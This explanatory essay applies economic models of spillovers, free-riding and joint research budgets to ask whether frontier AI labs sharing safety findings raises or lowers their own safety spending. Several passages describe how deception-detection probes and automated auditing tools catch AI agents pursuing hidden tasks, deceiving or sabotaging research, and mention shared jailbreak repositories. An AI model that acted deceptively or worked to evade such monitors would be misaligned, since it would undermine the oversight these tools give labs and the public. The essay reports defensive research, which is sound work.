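# Does pooling safety knowledge raise or lower frontier labs' own safety investment?

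## What labs can share and what counts as their own investment

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and staff, and each spends money, staff time and computing power on making its models safe. Much of what one lab learns from this work would be useful to the others. Suppose a lab works out how to detect deception in a model and gives the method to a rival that already has a team on the problem. The rival might cut the team because the method now exists, keep it as it was, or enlarge it because its people can now do more. All three are consistent with economic theory, and whether sharing makes AI safer depends a lot on which one happens.

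Pooling means that rival firms give one another safety findings, data, tools or incident reports. In March 2025, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the exchange. The Straits Times (September 2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reported OpenAI's announcement of this further joint project. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

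### What a lab can hand over

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists many ways labs could pool safety work, including joint testing, disclosure of incidents and near-misses, exchange of methods and metrics, and shared computing power. The effect on a lab's own safety budget depends on how much work the lab still has to do after the sharing.

A lab that receives a shared test suite has very little work left to do before using it. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source toolbox of safety tests, in October 2025. One language model, the "auditor", plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another, the "judge", scores the transcripts for things like deception. Petri works on any large language model, so a rival lab could run it on the day of the download. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made it a major part of how it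 checks whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The more realistic version takes some local work, because it needs the instructions and surrounding software that the lab actually deploys. A test suite also only finds faults, so the lab has to fund the fixes separately.

Incident and threat reports are useful almost as quickly. They cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and signs of dangerous capabilities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. A lab can try a rival's jailbreak on its own model the same afternoon. If it works, fixing the weakness may mean retraining the model or building a filter, and the lab pays for that itself. The Forum distinguishes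 this sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government authority after an event that meets a set definition.

Research results leave a lab far more to do, as in deception detection. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) and estimate whether the model is stating something it believes to be false. In one test, AI agents had instructions to pursue a hidden task that their user never requested, and the probes had to pick out the steps that served it. The best probes scored 98.7%, roughly the chance that a probe rates a step serving the hidden task above an innocent one.

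Any lab can use the dataset behind these probes, 163,016 labelled transcripts, because each label depends only on what the transcript contains and so holds for any model. A lab that receives it still has to run its own model over the transcripts, record the activations, train a new probe and decide what score should raise an alarm, because a probe trained on one model's activations doesn't transfer to another model. The lab would probably also want to add data, since only 5.5% of the transcripts include a model's reasoning and most of the settings are artificial.

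Labs may also have to tailor detectors to the kind of deception they fear. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler probes, trained on a small open model, on ten datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, a standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best all-purpose one 0.721, while picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues got much stronger results, on different tests, with more data and larger probes, so labs may come to need less of this tailoring, though they will still need to train probes on their own models.

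Google DeepMind met another obstacle when it adapted probes for Gemini, its main product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks. Existing designs, trained on short prompts, did badly on very long ones, and training directly on long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results. The team developed new designs, and its findings informed the probes that Google deployed. So even a freely available method required skilled in-house staff. Doing research also builds what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge.

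Labs can also share findings that a technique doesn't work, which other labs can act on immediately by stopping similar work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested sparse autoencoders, a technique that tries to break a model's internal activity into concepts a person can read. Plain probes were better at spotting harmful requests, especially in kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The team publicly announced that it had scaled the work back and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in sparse autoencoders. A rival that reads this and drops a similar project may spend less on safety without making its models any less safe.

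But firms have a reason to keep such findings secret. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modelled two firms with two possible lines of research. Each firm benefits when its competitor pursues a dead end, so neither reveals the ones it has found, and each wastes time and money on projects the other has already found fruitless.

### Spending, safety and what society would choose

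A lab's own safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power it spends on safety. Its safety level is how safe its systems end up being. That level depends on both the lab's own investment and what other labs share with it, so investment and safety level can move in opposite directions.

The link between them is the spillover, the benefit that one firm's research gives another without payment. A café that puts up an outdoor lamp also lights the doorway of the shop next door. The spillover rate is the share of the benefit that gets through, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, two labs spend $x_1$ and $x_2$, the spillover rate is $\theta$, and the safety level of the first lab is

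$$S_1 = x_1 + \theta x_2.$$

Suppose both labs spend 10 before they share anything, and that sharing then lets half of each lab's findings through.

| Situation | Each lab's own investment | Received from the other | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sharing, spending unchanged | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Sharing, each lab cuts to 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Sharing, each lab cuts to 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

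When both labs cut to 8, each spends a fifth less and ends up a fifth safer. Sharing leaves them less safe than before only if they cut by more than a third. The formula overstates the benefit of pooling because it assumes a lab can use a finding it receives without further work.

Safety investment also doesn't capture how fast a lab advances its capabilities, so a lab can invest much more in safety and become only somewhat safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that race one another and imposes a higher safety share on all of them. When safety takes 25% of their resources, they raise the share going to capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe still falls, but the faster race offsets part of the reduction.

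The level of safety investment that would be best for society is a separate matter. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the standard economic definition of an efficient level of care, the point at which one more unit of precaution costs as much as it adds to everyone's welfare. This includes the welfare of people who have never bought anything from a lab.

That point may lie above or below what labs spend today. Suppose a finding costs $8 million to produce and is worth $12 million to each of two labs. Without pooling, both labs pay, spending $16 million to learn the same thing twice. With pooling, they could learn it once for $8 million and lose nothing. Felstead counts avoiding redundant work among the reasons to share, which amounts to hoping that spending on some problems will fall. Now suppose the finding is worth only $6 million to each lab. Neither will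 pay $8 million for it alone, even though it is worth $12 million to the two together, before counting any benefit to the public. In this case, labs spend less than would be best for society.

A lab's own investment is also hard to measure, because safety investment can rise as an amount and fall as a share of the total in the same year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers, and doubles its total every six months. After six months, the same 5% is twice as much computing power. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, by contrast, was for 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, a fixed amount that shrinks as a share of the total whenever the company adds more.

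It is also hard to tell safety research from capability research, as Gan points out, and legitimate safety work can advance capability. Trout treats as a safety technique reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique is also central to how labs build their current systems. A lab that counts it as safety work will report a much larger safety budget than one that counts it as product development.

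### Why findings escape, and what that does to spending

Safety findings are intangible, so they spill over to other labs even when nobody sets up a pool. A training method or a list of warning signs is easy to copy, and the original owner still has it afterwards. Researchers publish a good deal of this work. Google DeepMind's team wrote up its probe work as a case study for other developers, and nine months later Hollinsworth and colleagues discussed those designs as predecessors of their own. Staff also take findings with them when they change jobs, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

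Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of knowledge and asked how well competition allocates resources to it. The problem is that a firm doing research bears the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply this to AI safety, arguing that companies bear the costs themselves but cannot fully capture the benefits. A published finding is a public good because one user doesn't deprive another and nobody can shut others out. A finding shared only among members of a pool is a club good. Outsiders can't use it, but each member is still tempted to let the others pay for the research.

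Trout also considers upfront costs. Exploratory research costs the same however many customers benefit, and the firm pays before it knows whether the research will succeed. If a safety technique costs $90 million to develop, a single company serving a market of 300 million users spends 30 cents per user. If three companies split that market equally and each has to develop the technique, each spends 90 cents per user, which makes the investment much less attractive. Large spillovers and high fixed costs lead Trout to "strongly suspect" that labs supply too little exploratory safety research.

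The argument is weaker for incremental work such as human-feedback training, which labs have refined at length, presumably because it pays. Trout's case rests on younger fields, such as methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy, where basic discoveries still seem to lie ahead. Trout reasons from how research markets generally behave and has no measurements of what labs would spend under other conditions. The supporting survey, in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research deserved more priority, measures opinion. Trout also reviews an opposing effect, in which firms sometimes overspend on safety improvements that win customers from rivals, although spillovers weaken it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which is relevant when judging the proposed remedy of compulsory insurance, but the reasoning about spillovers is textbook economics and doesn't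 depend on that remedy.

Underinvestment in this sense means that labs spend less than society would want. Their spending could still rise or fall when they begin to share more.

### How one lab's choice depends on another's

Frontier AI is an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each has to watch the others. For example, if one of two petrol stations facing each other cuts its price, the other loses customers the same day.

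Economists predict behaviour in such markets by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If whatever one lab learns reaches the other in full, each lab does better by not paying for the $8 million finding that is worth $6 million to each of them, whether or not the other pays. The equilibrium is therefore that neither pays, although each would gain $2 million if they split the cost equally.

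If the finding is worth $12 million to each lab, one lab can pay the $8 million cost and still come out $4 million ahead, while the other gets the full $12 million benefit without paying. The second lab is free-riding, which means relying on others' effort while contributing less than the group would want.

In that example the labs' choices are strategic substitutes, meaning when one does more, the other's best response is to do less. Neighbours who share a driveway are in this position after snow, because the more one shovels, the less is left for the other. With strategic complements, the best response to a rival doing more is to do more too. For two neighbours on a riverbank, a flood wall does little if water can come in through the plot next door, so the higher one builds, the more the other gains from building high too.

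When a lab receives a deception detector from a rival, its incentive to invest further depends on the cross effect, meaning whether knowledge from others lowers or raises the return on the lab's own next unit of investment. Suppose one more researcher would have uncovered ten new kinds of deceptive behaviour a year without the detector. If the detector already catches the easy ones, the researcher might now find four, and the lab has a reason to spend the salary elsewhere. If it takes over the drudgery, the researcher might find fifteen, and the lab has a reason to hire. Sharing one resource can lower the return on some work and raise it on other work. The dataset that Hollinsworth's team released would spare a receiving lab much of the work of writing and labelling transcripts, and it would probably make every hour the lab spends training probes more valuable.

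## When shared findings replace a firm's own effort

The same question arose in cybersecurity two decades ago, when the US government was encouraging competing companies to share information about attacks and defences, partly through industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled how sharing would affect each company's own security budget. In their model, no firm spends more once sharing begins, and most spend less, but a firm's security can still rise, fall or stay the same.

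There are two firms, each with a set of data that an attacker might breach. A firm spends $x$ on security and receives $y$ from its partner, where $y$ is the partner's spending multiplied by the spillover rate. Together $x$ and $y$ determine $P$, the chance of a breach, and a breach costs the firm $L$. The firm picks the $x$ that minimises its expected loss plus its spending:

$$P(x,y)\,L + x$$

For an AI lab, the breach could be a harmful failure of one of its models, and $x$ the lab's own safety investment.

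More spending always lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best place to stop is where

$$-\frac{\partial P(x,y)}{\partial x}\,L = 1.$$

The left side is the expected loss that one more dollar would prevent, and the right side is the dollar. A firm should keep spending as long as its next dollar would prevent more than a dollar of loss. What the partner shares affects the budget only by changing the left side. A shared method could therefore make a lab's models much safer without changing its budget, as long as the lab's next dollar would still prevent as much loss as before.

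In this model, neither firm wins or loses customers when the other suffers a breach. The authors left that effect out on purpose, to look for subtler obstacles to sharing. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes it and reports the opposite result, with sharing and spending rising together.

### When a partner's dollar does the same job

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of the partner's findings reduces the chance of a breach as much as a dollar of the firm's own spending, so that chance depends only on the sum of $x$ and $y$. The two labs in the earlier table each spent 10 on their own, then shared half of their findings. Each stopped at 10 because an eleventh unit wasn't worth its cost. If 5 units now arrive from the partner, a lab reaches the same stopping point after spending only 5 itself.

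But the partner is cutting too, so less arrives. The two labs settle at 6.67 each, because 6.67 plus half of 6.67 is 10. Both have cut by exactly a third, and both are precisely as safe as they were before. In general, two identical firms that would each spend $x^*$ alone end up spending

$$x = \frac{x^*}{1+\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the spillover rate. Each firm replaces its own spending one for one with whatever it receives. The firms save money, and anyone who hoped that sharing would make the systems safer gets nothing.

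If a large lab's shared findings are worth more than a small lab would have spent on its own, the small lab's best choice is to spend nothing. Gordon and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each spillover is smaller than what the recipient would have spent alone. Their assumption also excludes identical firms that share everything. For two such labs, only their total spending is determined, so they could spend 5 each, or one could spend 10 and the other nothing.

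### When sharing cuts spending and still makes firms safer

The additive case is special, because findings from a rival are rarely a perfect copy of what a lab would have found itself. The paper's next example is

$$P(x,y) = \frac{1}{(x+1)(y+1)}.$$

A firm's own defences and the ones it builds from its partner's findings can be pictured as two filters that an attack has to get past. If the borrowed filter stops half of all attacks, the firm's own filter has only half as many left to stop, so each dollar spent on it prevents half as much loss. The firm therefore spends less on its own filter, but it also has a second one that it didn't pay for.

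Suppose a breach costs 100. The table compares this case with an additive one, $P = 1/(1+x+y)$, chosen to have the same starting point. In the last row, the firms choose the spending that minimises their combined costs.

| | Additive: own spending | Additive: breach chance | Two filters: own spending | Two filters: breach chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 9 | 10% | 9 | 10% |
| Half of findings get through | 6 | 10% | 4.5 | 5.5% |
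| All findings get through, equal spending | 4.5 | 10% | 3.6 | 4.6% |
| All findings get through, best for both firms together | 6.6 | 7.1% | 4.8 | 2.9% |

With two filters and full sharing, each firm cuts its spending by 60%, and its chance of a breach falls by more than half. In the additive case, spending falls less and safety doesn't improve at all. The size of a budget cut is therefore a poor guide to how safety has changed.

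A drop in firms' own effort is also a poor guide to free-riding. More than three-quarters of the drop from 9 to 3.6 occurs because the two firms no longer need to find everything twice. Firms that cared about each other's losses as much as their own would make the same saving and drop to 4.8. Only the remaining drop, from 4.8 to 3.6, is free-riding. If a lab halved its safety budget after joining a pool, an outsider would need to know how much duplicated work had disappeared before calling the lab a free-rider.

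The 4.8 is the best spending for the two firms, though, and doesn't count harm to anyone else. If each breach also does 900 of damage to people outside the firms, the best spending for society with full sharing is about 11.6 each, more than the firms spent before they shared anything. None of the cut in spending is then desirable, even though the firms are safer than they were. Many of the worst outcomes people fear from AI would fall mostly on outsiders, so frontier labs are probably closer to this case.

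### When sharing makes firms less safe

Gordon and colleagues also construct a case in which safety falls. The breach function is

$$P(x,y) = \frac{e^{-x^2-2x}}{y+1},$$

and the loss is again 100. Alone, a firm spends 1.70 and has a 0.185% chance of a breach. When it receives 1 from a partner (which might be spending 4 and passing on a quarter of it), the firm cuts its own spending to 1.56 and the chance rises to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves 0.14 in spending and adds less than 0.01 to its expected loss. Outsiders who would suffer from a breach are worse off.

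The borrowed filter is the same in both examples, so the difference must come from the firm's own spending. In the previous example, the first unit of spending halved the risk and the ninth removed only a tenth of what was left, so a firm that cut back gave up its least effective effort. In this example, the first unit removes 95% of the risk and the second removes more than 99% of the remainder, so a firm that cuts back gives up effort that was removing nearly all the remaining risk. Some AI safeguards may work this way. If a model has ten equally dangerous jailbreaks, fixing the first removes a tenth of the risk, while fixing the last removes all the risk that remains.

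The paper's general test is to suppose the firm cuts its budget until it is exactly as safe as before sharing, then calculate how much loss another dollar would prevent. In the two-filter case, where the firm receives 1 from its partner, it would be back at its old 10% risk if it spent 4. At that point another dollar would prevent two dollars of loss, so the firm doesn't cut that far. It stops at about 6.1 and ends up safer. In the counterexample, another dollar would prevent only about 95 cents of loss, so the firm keeps cutting and ends up less safe.

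### The assumption behind the fall

In all of these examples spending falls because of an assumption about the cross effect. Gordon and colleagues assume that what a firm receives never raises the return on its own next dollar:

$$\frac{\partial^2 P}{\partial x\,\partial y} \ge 0.$$

Under that assumption, the first-order condition implies that spending falls or stays the same. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that, by the same proof, spending would rise if the sign were reversed, but it calls this case unrealistic.

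This doesn't look unrealistic for safety research. Suppose a lab knows that its model has one serious weakness, which would cost the lab $10 million if someone exploited it. The lab has ten equally likely candidates for the weakness, and each would cost $2 million to fix. Fixing one at random prevents $1 million of expected loss, so the lab does nothing. Then a rival shares an incident report that identifies the weakness. The same $2 million fix now prevents the full $10 million loss, so the lab pays for it. The shared report has raised the lab's own safety investment from zero to $2 million.

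If the rival had shared a finished fix instead, the lab would have had no reason to spend anything. So the cross effect probably depends on what the labs share. Shared findings tend to raise the return on a lab's own work when they show it where to look, and to lower that return when they complete the work. A model that treats everything a firm receives as a single quantity can't capture this difference.

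Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, writing with Zhou, later found another way for sharing to raise spending. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) gives the example of a company deciding whether to pay security consultants $1 million for the year. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which. Hiring them at once has an expected gain of $440,000. Waiting a month, and hiring them only if the savings are large, has an expected gain of $600,000. So the company waits, and there is a 50% chance that it never spends the money.

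Suppose information from other firms lets the company predict the savings with 85% accuracy. Hiring at once after a good forecast and waiting after a bad one is worth $646,000, more than waiting in both cases. The chance that the company spends the money rises to 57.5%.

The extra 7.5 percentage points are less encouraging than they sound, because they come entirely from cases in which the forecast was wrong and the company bought help that wasn't worth the price. If the forecast were perfect, the chance of buying would return to 50% and the company would only spend a month sooner. The paper notes that some overspending by the company's own standards could still be good for society, since the company ignores the harm a breach does to others. But sharing affects timing more reliably here. Labs that are unsure whether a safety measure is worth paying for might adopt it earlier if they could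 see how it worked elsewhere.

Even this result depends on the attacker not responding to what the firm does. Cai and Zhao (2023), in *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity investment*, let the attacker respond and found that sharing lowers the rate at which the firm invests. Their setting fits threats such as model theft and jailbreaks better than it fits accidents, which have no adversary. *Information Security Strategies for Information-Sharing Firms Considering a Strategic Hacker* finds that security investment and the sharing of security knowledge are substitutes when firms exchange little business information and complements when they exchange a lot. Those exchanges give a hacker more ways in, which is presumably why a partner's defences then matter more for a firm's own.

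The cross effect also operates within a single firm's budget. *Reducing the Challenges* considers a regulator that forces a firm to spend more on one security activity. If that activity raises the return on the firm's other security work, the firm spends at least as much on that work as before and becomes safer. If it lowers the return, the firm cuts the other work and may end up more or less safe. If the total budget can't grow and the firm had already divided it well, the forced spending makes the firm less safe. A pool could likewise make its members less safe if it required them to staff joint tests and write up incidents without increasing their safety budgets.

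### Two reasons why a pool can fail

Gordon and colleagues show that even when both firms share as agreed, they spend less on safety than would be best for the two together. In the two-filter example, each firm spends 3.6 under full sharing. At that point, one more dollar from either firm would prevent a dollar of its own expected loss and another dollar of its partner's. The firm ignores its partner's savings when deciding how much to spend, so it stops too early.

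Some members can also spend too much. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm spends just under 7 when 6.4 would be best for the pair, while its partner spends 6.3 when 8.45 would be best. The partner's findings spread more easily, so the pair would do better if the partner did a larger share of the work. A rule that every lab must raise its safety budget would make the first firm overspend even more.

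The second problem is that each firm would like to receive findings without giving any. With full sharing in the two-filter example, each firm's total cost (spending plus expected loss) is about 8.3. Suppose one firm announces that it will stop sharing but still receives everything from the other. The partner gets nothing and goes back to spending 9. The withholding firm receives all the findings from that spending, so its total cost falls to about 5.3, while the partner's rises to 19. If both withhold, each firm's total cost is 19.

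A firm withholds findings here because a partner that receives nothing works harder, and the firm benefits from that work. The firm isn't protecting trade secrets or trying to harm a competitor. This is the same cross effect as before, from the giver's side. If shared findings led the partner to invest more, sharing would bring more findings back, and the firm would lose this reason to withhold. A pool can also expel members who don't contribute, as the group in the 2015 example does.

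Liu, Ji and Mookerjee, whose summary appears in Schneier's *Sharing Security Information and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011), found that firms' sharing and investment depend on whether their information assets are complements or substitutes. When the assets are complementary, the firms share without outside pressure but then invest too little. When the assets are substitutes, neither firm shares, although both would gain from it. If a planner gets them to share anyway, they may still invest too little, or they may enter an arms race and invest too much.

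Gordon and colleagues examine a remedy that charges each member for the others' losses. In the two-filter example, whenever one firm suffers a breach, the other pays the pool 100. In return, each firm receives a fixed payment of about 2.9, the loss its partner would expect if both firms did what was best for the pair. If they do, the charge and the payment cancel out on average. But a firm that withholds a useful finding or cuts its research too far pays for the damage to its partner. Each firm therefore minimizes its own costs by doing what is best for both, which includes sharing everything.

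Under this scheme, whoever runs the pool must verify each loss and work out how every member's risk depends on everyone's spending. The authors analyse what they call the extreme case, where everybody knows all of this. Nobody has that knowledge about frontier AI, and a lab could not pay for a catastrophe at a rival. A cruder version seems more feasible, with charges for specific, verifiable incidents that a member could have helped prevent.

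### Discoveries and careless releases

In the model so far, each firm cares only about its own breaches. Some AI risks are shared more directly, because everyone suffers if any lab causes a disaster. Building on Hirshleifer (1983), Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, considers people whose efforts all feed into one common outcome. He uses the example of defending a city. If everyone helps to build a single wall and its strength determines the city's safety, safety depends on total effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best effort, a case known as best shot. If attackers will come over the lowest stretch of the wall, safety depends on the weakest effort.

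A research discovery is close to best shot, because once one lab shares a reliable way to detect deception, a second lab's inferior method adds little. In Varian's model, only the party that gains the most relative to its costs then does any work. Much of this is efficient, since one discovery is enough. But that lab still does too little for the group, and it may be the wrong lab, because the one that cares most about safety isn't necessarily the one that can do the research most cheaply.

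The outcome also depends on which lab commits first. If the lab that cares most about safety can commit first to staying out, it may leave the work to a lab that cares less, and everyone ends up less safe. Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance would address this indirectly. If the insurer were a mutual owned by the labs, requiring every lab to join would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research.

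Several labs trying different approaches have a better chance that one will succeed, so real research isn't purely best shot. Some findings also add up. Natarajan and colleagues found that different kinds of deception call for different probes, so two labs that each built some would cover more than either alone. That is nearer to total effort, where free-riding is still a problem. Varian shows that when members are identical, the combined effort they choose stays the same however many join, while the amount that would be best for the group keeps growing.

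Careless deployment is much closer to a weakest-link problem, because if one lab releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, its rivals' caution does nothing to contain it. Suppose one lab would like every lab to put in 10 units of effort, but another finds safety work expensive and stops at 4. In a pure weakest-link case, the first lab also stops at 4, because its extra effort would change nothing. If the first lab then shares tools that make safety work cheaper for the second, and the second raises its effort to 6, the first has a reason to go up to 6 as well. Pooling then raises the sharing lab's own investment, the opposite of what happens when shared findings replace effort.

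Free-riding is also much less of a problem. With identical members, the best outcome they can reach without coordination is also the best for the group, however many there are. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three cases in experiments with people and found, as predicted, the least free-riding under the weakest link and the most under best shot.

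When safety depends on the weakest link, members can settle anywhere below the highest level of effort they could sustain, even at zero, if each expects little from the others. Varian thinks the highest level is the natural outcome, since everyone prefers it. Labs might need to see one another's safety work before they believed that, and joint testing could help. The pure weakest-link model also overstates how far a careful lab would cut back, because the lab still has to worry about harm from its own models. And a pool does nothing to improve the weakest link if the least careful lab isn't a member.

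Liability for accidents also works differently when safety depends on the least careful lab. If one lab had to compensate another for every failure, the second would lose its reason to be careful, but both need to be. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only a party that falls below it pays. If the standard is right and one lab meets it, the other's best choice is to meet it too.

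## Sharing results compared with setting budgets together

The two firms in Gordon and colleagues' model share findings, but each decides alone how much to spend. Rivals can also agree on how much research each will do. In the 1980s, competing electronics firms in Europe, the United States and Japan were running joint research programmes. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, built a model in which firms do more research when they set their budgets together, provided that enough of each firm's research benefits its rival. The natural prediction had been that partners would do less research because they would stop duplicating each other's work.

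### Research first, then sales

Two firms make the same product, and research lowers what each unit costs to make. When a firm does an amount $x_i$ of research and its rival does $x_j$, the firm's unit cost is

$$c_i = A - x_i - \beta x_j.$$

Here $A$ is the unit cost before any research, and $\beta$ is the spillover rate, written as $\theta$ in earlier formulas. An amount $x of research costs $\gamma x^2/2$, so each further unit costs more than the last. The product's price is $a - bQ$, which falls as the firms' total output $Q$ grows.

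The firms first choose how much research to do, and then how much to produce. For any given amounts of research, each firm ends up producing

$$q_i = \frac{(a-A) + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j}{3b}$$

and earns a profit of $bq_i^2 - \gamma x_i^2/2$. Both firms foresee this when they choose their research. If each maximises its own profit, both do

$$x^* = \frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (2-\beta)(1+\beta)}.$$

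If they set their research together to maximise combined profit, but still compete for customers afterwards, both do

$$\hat{x} = \frac{(a-A)(1+\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (1+\beta)^2}.$$

The table shows the results for $a-A=10$, $b=1$ and $\gamma=2$. Effective research, $(1+\beta)x$, is a firm's own research plus what it receives, and it determines how much the firm's unit cost falls.

| Spillover rate | Own research, separate budgets | Own research, joint budgets | Effective research, separate budgets | Effective research, joint budgets |
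|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 2.86 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 8.00 |

When firms set their budgets separately, going from no sharing to full sharing halves each firm's research and leaves its unit cost unchanged. Because research of $x$ costs $x^2$ in this example, each firm's research spending falls by three quarters, from 8.2 to 2.0.

When firms set budgets jointly, sharing instead raises each firm's own research from 1.25 to 4.00. That is also 40% more than the 2.86 each firm did when it kept its findings secret and set its own budget. Two rivals that moved from secrecy and separate budgets to full sharing and joint budgets would each spend about twice as much as before.

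The 1988 paper assumed that the spillover rate stays the same when firms begin to cooperate. In a correction to it, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that spillovers are higher among members of an agreement than among firms outside one, and that they probably also depend on the type of research. General findings are harder to keep secret than the details of a particular product. A method for detecting deception would presumably leak more than the settings of one lab's filter.

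### Why the threshold is one half

The two kinds of budget lead to the same amount of research at a spillover rate of one half because a firm's output depends twice as strongly on its own cost as on its rival's. One unit of research lowers the researching firm's cost by 1, which makes it a tougher competitor and subtracts 1 from the numerator of its rival's output formula. The same unit lowers the rival's cost by $\beta$, which adds $2\beta$ to that numerator. The net effect is $2\beta-1$, so the rival gains if more than half of the research spills over, loses if less does, and is unaffected at exactly half.

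A firm that sets its own budget ignores this effect and counts only its own gain, $2-\beta$, which shrinks as the spillover rate $\beta$ rises because spillovers strengthen its competitor. When the firms decide together, they also count the effect on the rival, $2\beta-1$, so the total is $(2-\beta)+(2\beta-1)=1+\beta$. When $\beta$ is one half, the help and harm to the rival cancel out, so the firms choose the same budgets together as they would separately.

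Joint budgets raise research once enough of it spills over to rivals, and this threshold is lower when firms' products differ. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, rates product similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When firms compete by choosing quantities, the threshold is half the similarity, however many firms there are. At a similarity of 0.4, joint budgets raise research once a fifth of it spills over. When firms compete on price, the threshold is higher because research hurts rivals more. For two firms with a similarity of 0.8, it is 0.59, compared with 0.40 under quantity competition, and a third firm raises it to 0.62.

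If firms don't compete for customers, the threshold is zero. This fits Gordon and colleagues' model, in which neither firm could take customers from the other and setting budgets together raised spending under full sharing.

Firms also prefer joint budgets when spillovers are low, and in that case joint budgets reduce research. In the example with no spillovers, each firm earns 10.2 with separate budgets and 12.5 with joint ones. Each would earn 11.1 if neither did any research, so competition has pushed them into research that leaves both worse off. Amir, Garcia and colleagues, in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, point out that consumers and society benefit from this research, so an agreement that lets the firms avoid it helps them at everyone else's expense. Leahy and Neary, in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, extended the analysis to many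 firms and more general markets, and found that cooperating on research is always profitable for the firms. Labs' wish to plan their safety budgets together would therefore not be evidence that the budgets will grow.

### Sharing without joint budgets

*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) treats sharing results and setting budgets together as separate choices. Firms can do neither, either one, or both, so there are four cases. An agreement to exchange safety information, like the one six AI companies signed in 2025, involves sharing results without setting budgets together.

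Their model also differs in that spending itself spills over. A firm benefits from a share of its rival's spending as if that money had gone into its own laboratory, and diminishing returns apply to the firm's own spending plus that share. Burr, Knauff and Stepanova (2013) give formulas for this version in *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers*. The next table applies them to the same example, assuming that nothing leaks unless the firms agree to share.

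| Regime | Spending per firm | Effective research | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, separate budgets | 8.16 | 2.86 | 10.2 |
| No sharing, joint budgets | 1.56 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 0.78 | 1.25 | 13.3 |
| Full sharing, joint budgets | 4.08 | 2.86 | 14.3 |

Sharing alone cuts each firm's spending by 90% and its effective research by more than half. The firms' costs are higher than without sharing, but their profits rise because they spend less on trying to outdo each other. If some findings leak from the start, effective research is lower under sharing alone than under any other regime.

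When the firms also set their budgets together, spending rises fivefold, from 0.78 to 4.08. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, summarise the earlier result that sharing results and setting budgets together leads to lower prices and higher profits than doing only one or neither. They also found that prices would sometimes be lower still if the industry split into two competing ventures, each with full sharing and joint budgets. However, Hinloopen found that nearly identical firms that compete on price may do less research in such a venture than they did as competitors, if little of their research leaked beforehand.

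But 4.08 is only half of the 8.16 that each firm spent before any sharing, and it gives each firm the same effective research. Whether a firm's own spending rises therefore depends on how much research already leaked. If half did, each firm would have been spending 2.67, and moving to full sharing with joint budgets would raise that to 4.08. In this example, the move raises spending if more than about 31% leaked beforehand. Labs already publish a good deal of their safety research, so they may be above that level, but nobody knows the actual rate.

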